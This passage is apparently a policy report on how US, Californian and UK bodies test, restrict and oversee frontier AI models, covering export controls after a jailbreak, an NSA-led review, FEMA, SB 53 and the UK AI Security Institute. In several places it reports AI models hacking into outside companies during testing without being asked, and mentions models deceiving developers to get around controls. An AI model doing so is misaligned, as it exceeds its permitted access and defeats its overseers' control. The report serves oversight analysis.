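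These were the company's own tests. Outside experts gave them some support in an open letter, arguing that other leading models had the same problem. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether those tests compared Fable 5 with other models.

### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June. Chris Fall, who then led the centre, and Cairncross both held technical meetings. Two more senior officials, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, Transformer reported. Bessent and Cairncross also clashed, because Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

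Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

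The evidence for lifting the controls is clearer than the evidence for imposing them, because Anthropic had made a specific fix and the centre had tested it. Officials still had no general standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Anthropic has proposed one and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The proposal is sensible, but officials may come to judge these companies on a scale that the companies wrote.

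### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as explaining that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and that the government had then asked for a limited start. CNN's Gold reported that the request came from the White House, and that OpenAI objected that this way of working was not sustainable. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the launch followed the next day.

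Less is known about this decision than about the export controls. The US centre again played a marginal role, according to Transformer, and published accounts do not establish which office assessed GPT-5.6 or what it found. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order for a court to review. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is plausible and would explain why a request was enough.

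### What Executive Order 14409 assigns

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the export controls. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which concerns the release of frontier models, puts three departments in charge, requires them to consult three other offices, and names the officials through whom most of them must act.

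| Office | Role in section 3 as a whole | Role in designating a model |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads | None listed |
| Department of War, through the NSA director | Leads | NSA director decides |
| Homeland Security, through the CISA director | Leads | CISA director consulted |
| White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director | Consulted | National Cyber Director consulted |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Consulted | Consulted |
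| Commerce, through the NIST director | Consulted | None listed |

The offices had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting several officials, none of them from Commerce. The order never mentions the US centre. The centre's only route into the process is through the NIST director, whom the lead departments must consult on section 3 generally.

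A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The US centre took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, so 30 days may be enough for one agency to test a model, but it leaves little time to fix what the testers find.

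Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out that a developer can refuse to hand over its model but cannot contest the NSA's classification, or even see the benchmark behind it.

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a stark contradiction of this promise, but the clause limits only what section 3 itself authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce relied on such powers, though Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considers their use here "on very shaky legal ground".

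In practice, the voluntary review and the compulsory restrictions now work together. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June order. A developer that declines the review therefore risks a restriction, which a different department could impose without publishing its evidence.

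The order also does little to ensure that agencies have the resources to carry it out. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), told Congress that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking needs and which organisations should do it. The Treasury, for example, must set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find, but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Kessler's bureau, by contrast, was seeking $301 million for enforcement, about thirty times what Congress gives the centre he had named as the assessor.

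### Biological risk and loss of control

The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or the loss of human control over a model. A model that was poor at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model, so its developer would have no reason under the order to offer it for review.

The US centre still tests for biological and chemical dangers, but no law requires it to, and the June order gave it no access of its own. The order gives the NSA a clear task, but only for cyber capabilities. Biological risk is therefore close to a responsibility gap, avoided only because the centre includes it in its own list of tasks.

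Loss of control overlaps with cyber risk, so the NSA's benchmark would catch part of it. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during testing, and Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents of its own. A benchmark of cyber capabilities can show whether a model can break into an outside system, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will do so without being asked, as OpenAI's models did.

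The timing of the review is also a problem. These break-ins happened while developers were testing their models, but the order's 30-day period comes just before release, when a developer may already have been running the model internally for months. Developers can approach the government earlier but are not required to.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the voluntary framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The Center for American Progress wrote that the administration had reportedly finalised the text in early August.

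Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on who reviews a model, how long the review lasts and what consequences it has. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for the most important technology in the world. CNN's Gold found that even the companies were confused about which kinds of model the review covered.

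The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the framework has closed the gaps in the order, for example by adding biological tests or giving the US centre a part. By late August the NSA had taken a key role in the testing programme and wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

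The Center for American Progress also worries about abuse. It argues that under secret rules, an administration could give a friendly organisation early access to a model or hold back a competitor's release, and nobody outside would know. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but says the arrangement would make such abuse hard to detect and the administration's record gives little reason for trust.

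### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that the companies would in effect police themselves. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

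On 4 October he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to Trump and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the US centre and issued the export controls.

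The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Ashley Gold (2026) wrote in Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the report will cover attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The last two are the risks the June order left out.

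Commissioning the report is a step forward, but an advisory council doesn't test models, so it would need results from the US centre, the NSA or the companies. The council is also unlikely to look independent, since Sacks joined it earlier in the year. He had accused Anthropic of stoking fear about AI to win favourable regulation, and he reportedly led the opposition to the 90-day review.

Two of the force's leaders, Clayton and Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Another, Michael, will build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. A company that reported late would have broken a promise, and officials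 would need some other legal power to punish it.

The 120 days end on 12 February 2027. By early December, neither the force's conclusions nor the risk report had appeared, and the commentary *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (RealClearPolitics, 2026) was still discussing what the force had a chance to do.

### The case for many agencies

Administration officials defend the division of work, telling CNN's Gold that it suits a technology that touches so many industries. Others in Washington added that a regulatory system built now could soon be out of date. The events of June give some support to the officials' argument. Bessent understood what an attack on the banks would mean and had the trust of companies that run critical infrastructure, neither of which a testing centre in a standards agency could have supplied.

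Critics reply that the agencies do not know who is responsible for what. An AI policy expert close to the discussions called the situation "somewhat of a mess". Much of the industry would prefer the US centre to be the government's main contact for testing and standards, because the centre has the expertise and the agreements. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply equally to all.

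The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the decisions in June. Involving many agencies helps when each contributes what it knows before someone decides. In June, divided authority led to quarrels but brought little of that expertise into the decisions. Commerce imposed the controls within about a day of Jassy's call, without an interagency review. Seven senior officials from several offices took part in the calls, but no procedure ensured that the centre's findings reached them or that anyone responded to those findings.

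One agency could be responsible for the assessment and still draw on the others. The Treasury could advise on banks and the NSA on classified threats, while the responsible agency collected their findings, tested the model and gave its conclusion to the official with the power to act. The June order comes closest to this for cyber risk, where the NSA director decides after consulting others. But that decision only labels the model, and the order does not say what must happen if a model is too dangerous to release.

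### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI mandate, but it has begun to examine frontier developers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible breaches of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

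The FTC is using its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Unlike the US centre, it can issue subpoenas, which companies cannot simply decline. But its power over business practices is poorly suited to risk assessment. It fits questions about whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, and a company that described a dangerous model accurately might have little to fear from a charge of deception. The FTC also usually examines past conduct, so it may learn a great deal about the July break-ins without being able to judge the next model before release.

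As chairman of the FTC, Ferguson is investigating companies whose voluntary cooperation he needs as a leader of the Super Intelligence Force. A company might be less willing to tell the force about an incident if it expected the FTC to use the report against it.

### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would replace these improvised arrangements with a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

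| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The MONITOR Act would change the incentives most. At present, developers can release a model unless an official intervenes. If release required approval, an unassessed model would stay unreleased, and its developer would press the regulator to assess it. But an understaffed regulator could delay harmless models or approve models after only a cursory review.

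The SAFE AI Act deals best with access. Evaluators working inside a company could see a model during development, when the July break-ins occurred, rather than only in the weeks before release. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

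The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator the most discretion, because the regulator could block a model without a binding standard to measure it against. Decisions like the one Lutnick made in June would have a firmer legal basis, but companies would still find them hard to predict. The Center for American Progress, which in the summer described the bill as an early attempt to address the problem, wants any power to restrict models to come with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

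All three proposals would place the new regulator under the commerce secretary, the official who signed the June letter. A statutory duty to evaluate models would make it harder for a secretary to act without evidence, but the secretary could still ignore the evidence unless the law also required a public reply to the evaluators' findings. Congress has passed none of the three, and they face the same January deadline as the AI Security and Innovation Act.

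## Laws that give the task to emergency agencies: FEMA and California

The bills before Congress would create a new regulator for frontier AI, but two laws already give part of the work to emergency agencies. A 2022 federal act makes the Department of Homeland Security and its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing threats to civilisation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

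### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, gives as examples severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. It does not name AI.

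An earlier version of the bill gave the assessment to a committee, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final act gives it to the secretary of homeland security and the FEMA administrator, who must coordinate with many other officials. One of them is the under secretary of commerce who runs NIST, so the US testing centre has at least an indirect way to contribute.

| Duty under the act | Deadline |
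|---|---|
| Report to four congressional committees on catastrophic and existential risk | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, added to each federal interagency operational plan | None |
| National exercise to test the strategy | One year after the strategy |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise |

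Because the strategy has no deadline, the exercise and the last report may never fall due.

The report, due every ten years, must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. It must also estimate the likelihood and consequences of each major threat, where that is feasible and credible, and explain what limits the secretary's ability to assess them. But a closing clause in the U.S. Code states that the act gives the secretary no new authority beyond coordinating this work, so Homeland Security cannot use the act to demand access to an AI model.

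### RAND's assessment of AI

Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for the department. RAND announced the result in its newsletter, *Policy Currents* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the report to Congress was due. The findings do not necessarily represent the department's official view.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) searched research databases for unclassified work on six hazards and summarised it in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They defined "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. A literature review works well for asteroids because astronomers publish their observations, but less well for frontier AI because developers don't publish much of the best evidence about their models.

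Researchers have published probabilities for some hazards. The yearly chance of a supervolcanic eruption, for example, is about 6.7 in 100,000, or roughly 0.2% over the act's 30 years. Willis and colleagues gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. They called its likelihood "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, which probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. They did cite surveys of AI researchers, which they treated as a record of opinion. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5% in 2016 and 2022, and at 2% in a slightly different survey in 2019.

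Willis and colleagues mainly found that AI makes other dangers worse. AI might help a malicious user design a pathogen, though the user would still need a laboratory to make it. A faulty warning system might convince a leader that a nuclear attack had begun. The researchers found too little evidence that such effects would add up to a global catastrophe within 30 years, and "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humans in that time.

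This is not a reason for reassurance. Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean low probability. Their 30-year judgement is also hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk. And the evidence has changed since 2024. The models that broke into outside companies during tests in 2026 did not exist when RAND was writing.

The assessment's most awkward finding for FEMA is that response and recovery, which the agency does best, are "not applicable" to AI, because Willis and colleagues judged the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe too uncertain. The assessment sorts countermeasures into four groups: preventing a hazard, disrupting the way it causes harm, reducing the severity of its effects, and responding and recovering afterwards. For AI, Willis and colleagues filled in the first two groups with measures such as safer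 development, a pause, human oversight and the ability to withdraw a faulty system, but listed nothing for reducing severity.

That judgement seems too strong. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a person or an AI system shut down the grid. The act directs planners to assume that infrastructure has failed, state governments are overwhelmed and the military is unavailable, whatever the cause. FEMA's current national exercise, which began in April 2026 and runs into 2027, also focuses on damage to infrastructure, in this case from simulated cyberattacks that a terrorist group helped carry out, according to the policy news service Legis1. Electricity companies and the state of Colorado are taking part. Most of what they practise would also be useful after an AI-assisted attack, although the government does not publish the results of these exercises.

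### FEMA since the assessment

RAND advised governments to write plans for the hazards on which they had adequate evidence. This gave FEMA a reason to delay writing a plan for AI. FEMA does not appear to have published the strategy that the act requires.

In March 2025, the White House separately ordered the national security adviser, working with the budget office, to produce a National Risk Register within 240 days. The White House then published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June 2026, and the foreword presents the strategy as a way to keep any "adversary or danger" from holding the country at risk. Neither document replaces the strategy for civilians that the act requires in each operational plan. The register is also a second list of national risks, assigned to an official other than the two Congress named.

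The next report to Congress is due in December 2033. Homeland Security may update the assessment sooner but does not have to. A ten-year interval is sensible for asteroids, since one large enough to devastate the planet arrives about once in ten million years, but it is far too long for AI. One safeguard that RAND described was a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. Within three months of publication, President Trump revoked the Biden order that contained it.

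FEMA would also struggle to do the work. The Government Accountability Office's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) found that more than 4,300 employees left in fiscal 2025, 55% more than the year before. By April 2026 the agency had 20,968 staff, about a sixth below its average for fiscal 2025. It had withdrawn its strategic plan in 2025 without replacing it, and it cut its workforce without checking whether it could still carry out its statutory duties. FEMA's administrator is one of the two officials the act makes responsible, but the agency had no Senate-confirmed administrator from January 2025 to August 2026, and four people filled the post in turn. *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA* (Aoun Angueira, 2026) reported that the new administrator, Cameron Hamilton, had led the agency temporarily in 2025 and lost the job after publicly opposing the agency's abolition.

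FEMA is established in statute, and a law passed after Hurricane Katrina forbids the secretary of homeland security to substantially reduce the agency's functions or its ability to perform them. The agency survived the president's threat to abolish it, but the law did not prevent the loss of thousands of staff. The bills that would put the US testing centre into law could likewise keep the centre in existence without keeping it able to do its work.

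Even a fully staffed FEMA would need new methods for AI. Its main public tool for comparing dangers, the National Risk Index, covers 18 natural hazards. It estimates the expected yearly loss from each, mostly using historical records of how often the hazard has struck and how much damage it did. AI has no such record. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that FEMA had not consistently tested how much the index's results depend on its assumptions. Homeland Security rejected a recommendation to run these tests when the index changes, saying it plans no more data updates.

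### What developers send to California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or have begun to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

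They must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The federal review is voluntary and takes place just before release, whereas this requirement covers the earlier period, when a developer may already be using the model to write code or do research.

The developer, however, writes both the assessment and the summary. It must send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A California Assembly committee's analysis from September 2025 noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. The bill only required them to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company that ran weak tests could therefore comply by describing them accurately.

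Earlier drafts gave Cal OES no such role. According to another California Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version of the bill sent incident reports to the attorney general and would have required outside audits from 2030. The final law moved the reports to Cal OES and dropped the audits, the provision under which someone other than the developer would have checked the work.

### Incident reports and enforcement

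All frontier developers, including the smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the same confidential portal that developers use. The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the portal.

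The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists what counts as an incident: death or injury from the misuse of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and rogue behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. These criteria set a high bar. When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last category might have applied. That category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. A developer in that position could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report, even though an assessor would want to study such a near miss.

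The attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be liable for failing to file a report, making false statements or breaking its own published framework. These are definite things for the attorney general to check, but a developer whose framework promises little is less likely to break it.

Cal OES must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the public does not yet know how many incidents the office has received. The report will be anonymised, as Johnson (2025) explained for the news site CalMatters, so readers will learn little about particular companies and will not find out which models were involved. The law, as reproduced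 by Counsel Stack, also requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The annual report does not include the developers' summaries of risk from internal use.

The office could receive less incident reporting than it does now. It may designate federal rules or guidance at least as strict as California's on incident reporting, and a developer could then comply by following those instead. NIST's October 2026 guidance on control incidents includes notifying the government, but it would be a weak substitute because it is voluntary.

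### Receiving an assessment and making one

A duty to receive an assessment is much smaller than a duty to make one. An agency that receives assessments needs a secure inbox and someone to read them. An agency that makes one has to examine the model, choose the tests, reach its own conclusion and answer for any mistakes. Checking an assessment is an intermediate task, in which the agency repeats some of the developer's tests or at least asks for the evidence behind them. SB 53 requires Cal OES to receive assessments and review incident reports, but gives it no power to test a model. The federal act requires Homeland Security to make an assessment. As far as the public can see, the department did so by commissioning a review of other people's research.

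There is still a reasonable case for emergency agencies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that Homeland Security is the natural leader of preparations for AI emergencies, because they could spread across several sectors and the department already coordinates the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure. Most AI testers know little about evacuating a city or keeping water running. Emergency officials are also used to acting on uncertain warnings. But CSET adds that the department and its partners need more AI expertise, and its argument is about preparing for emergencies, which takes different skills from judging whether a new model could cause one.

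Suppose a developer's quarterly summary to Cal OES says that its new model cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. An emergency planner can file the statement or ask what would happen if it were wrong. To check it, the planner would need biologists, access to the model without its safeguards, and time to run tests. The US testing centre has some of these, and SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to the federal government. But the law does not require Cal OES to seek a technical opinion or federal officials to give one.

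New York gave the task to a financial regulator instead. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office is to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A financial regulator may know no more about AI than an emergency office does, but its staff are used to questioning companies' accounts of their own risks. How well the new office assesses developers will depend largely on whether it hires people who can test those accounts.

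Illinois has gone further on checking. In early July 2026 it became the first state to require a third-party audit of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026). Bailey regards such state laws as the start of a fifty-state patchwork and wants a national standard for audits instead. An audit brings in the outside judgement that California dropped from its bill and spares the state from hiring its own testers, but it does not make a public body responsible for the assessment. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with financial audits, the auditors will have a reason not to look too hard, and the state will still need someone able to recognise a bad audit.

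## The United Kingdom: a safety institute, sector regulators and a risk register

Unlike California, Britain has a public body that can test frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release, and the government describes it as the world's leading public body for AI safety research. The government also assigns each national risk to a ministry, called the lead government department, which is responsible for planning for it. But no British law requires anyone to test a frontier model, or requires a minister or developer to act on a bad result.

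### Who does what

Until the summer of 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) did most of the government's work on AI. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the department. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries. Online safety went to the culture department, and science to the business department.

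| Body | Work on AI | Power over a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, in the Cabinet Office | Tests models and researches safeguards | None |
| AI Taskforce, in the prime minister's office | Drives AI strategy | None |
| Resilience officials, in the Cabinet Office | Compile the national risk assessment and register | None |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Illegal and harmful content online | Can act against the online services it regulates |
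| Information Commissioner | Use of personal data | Can investigate and fine a developer that misuses personal data |
| Financial Conduct Authority | AI in financial firms | Can act against the firms that use the model |

The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned in July that moving DSIT's responsibilities would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus, just as the ministry was recovering from the upheaval of its creation in 2023. In September ministers admitted that parts of DSIT had still not been assigned to another department, as Saskia Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

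### The AI Security Institute

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, grew out of a government taskforce in November 2023. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that AISI took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while DSIT kept the work on using AI in public services.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. It has reported a budget of £66 million a year, several times that of the US centre. DSIT wrote in its last annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. The 2026 Budget added £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government's announcement gave no separate figure for testing.

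Developers decide whether AISI gets access to their models. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that by the following spring AISI still lacked access to some models, and that a committee of MPs called on the next government to name the companies that had refused. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents show that access has since improved.

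The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to the subject in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November. It praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. In such a disagreement, the developer's judgement prevails.

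The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several are missing elements of ownership, such as legal powers to examine models, require incident reports or halt a release. The first gap on the list is more basic. The government has not defined how much risk is acceptable, so AISI can measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory but has no agreed limit to compare the result with.

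AISI also has no statutory basis. Burnham moved it to another department by announcement, and a prime minister could close it the same way. For now, the move has brought it closer to senior decision-makers. Jade Leung, previously its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September and also advises the AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's findings should therefore reach the people who write AI strategy. But those people are also responsible for getting economic growth out of AI, and no law protects AISI if its findings conflict with that goal.

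### Sector regulators and the central risk function

The Conservative government decided in 2023 not to create an AI regulator. It asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. A bank that uses a frontier model to assess loans answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for how it treats its customers. If the same model leaks personal details, the Information Commissioner handles it. If the model spreads illegal material through a social network, Ofcom can act against the network. The regulators coordinate through a joint forum, but the forum cannot extend their powers.

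None of these regulators has the job of examining a general-purpose model before companies use it. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned about the risks of frontier AI, but it supervises banks and cannot order a developer to change a model. Iqbal Mohamed, an MP, argued in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that regulators can audit a service that people provide, but have no equivalent way to enforce the rules when an AI tool provides it.

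In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a similar view. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says that among the problems with existing protections are that regulators are fragmented and limited in what they can do. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

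The UK government had planned for risks that fall between regulators. Its 2024 policy statement, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, announced a central team to assess risks across sectors. The team, DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, began work in autumn 2023 and kept a register of AI risks, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Another minister added, also in Parallel Parliament, that the function identified which part of government owned each risk.

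The function could name an owner, but there is no sign that it could make the owner act. The public also could not check its work. Ministers promised to start publishing the register in spring 2024, according to Parallel Parliament, but do not appear to have done so.

It is unclear whether the function still exists. The July fact sheet does not mention it, but the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a guide for government departments, still describes it as part of DSIT and encourages departments to share their records of AI risks with it. If no department has taken it over, nobody now has the job of keeping the list of who is responsible for what.

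### The missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme that July but has not introduced a bill.

In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had hesitated over AI safety for fear of slowing growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) told another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October ministers still could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should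 address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). By December the government planned to seek an international agreement first, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he feared Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone. Officials worry more narrowly that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in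 Britain.

The officials' worry is reasonable, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and give AISI early access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it. But this is an argument only against putting duties on developers. Parliament could instead require AISI to test every frontier model it can get access to, and require a minister to reply to each serious finding within a fixed time. Developers would not have to do anything new. Some might become warier of a tester whose findings had consequences, but that is a smaller risk than the one Reynolds described.

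The government has also moved in a different direction from Reynolds. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October it proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, ministers will have a legal means of getting access to the models. Because the power is discretionary, they could also choose not to use it, especially if they believed that using it would make the companies less cooperative.

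### A warning about biological weapons

At several points between a test result and a decision, nobody has to act, and biological weapons are a good example. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, AISI reported in December 2025 that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts with laboratory work they previously could not do. In one of its studies, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. In October 2026 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

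Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model helps novices far more than any earlier one did. AISI might never have found this, because the developer did not have to submit the model and AISI did not have to test it for biological risks. AISI tells the developer what it found. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or delay the release, but it can also decide that AISI is wrong and release the model anyway.

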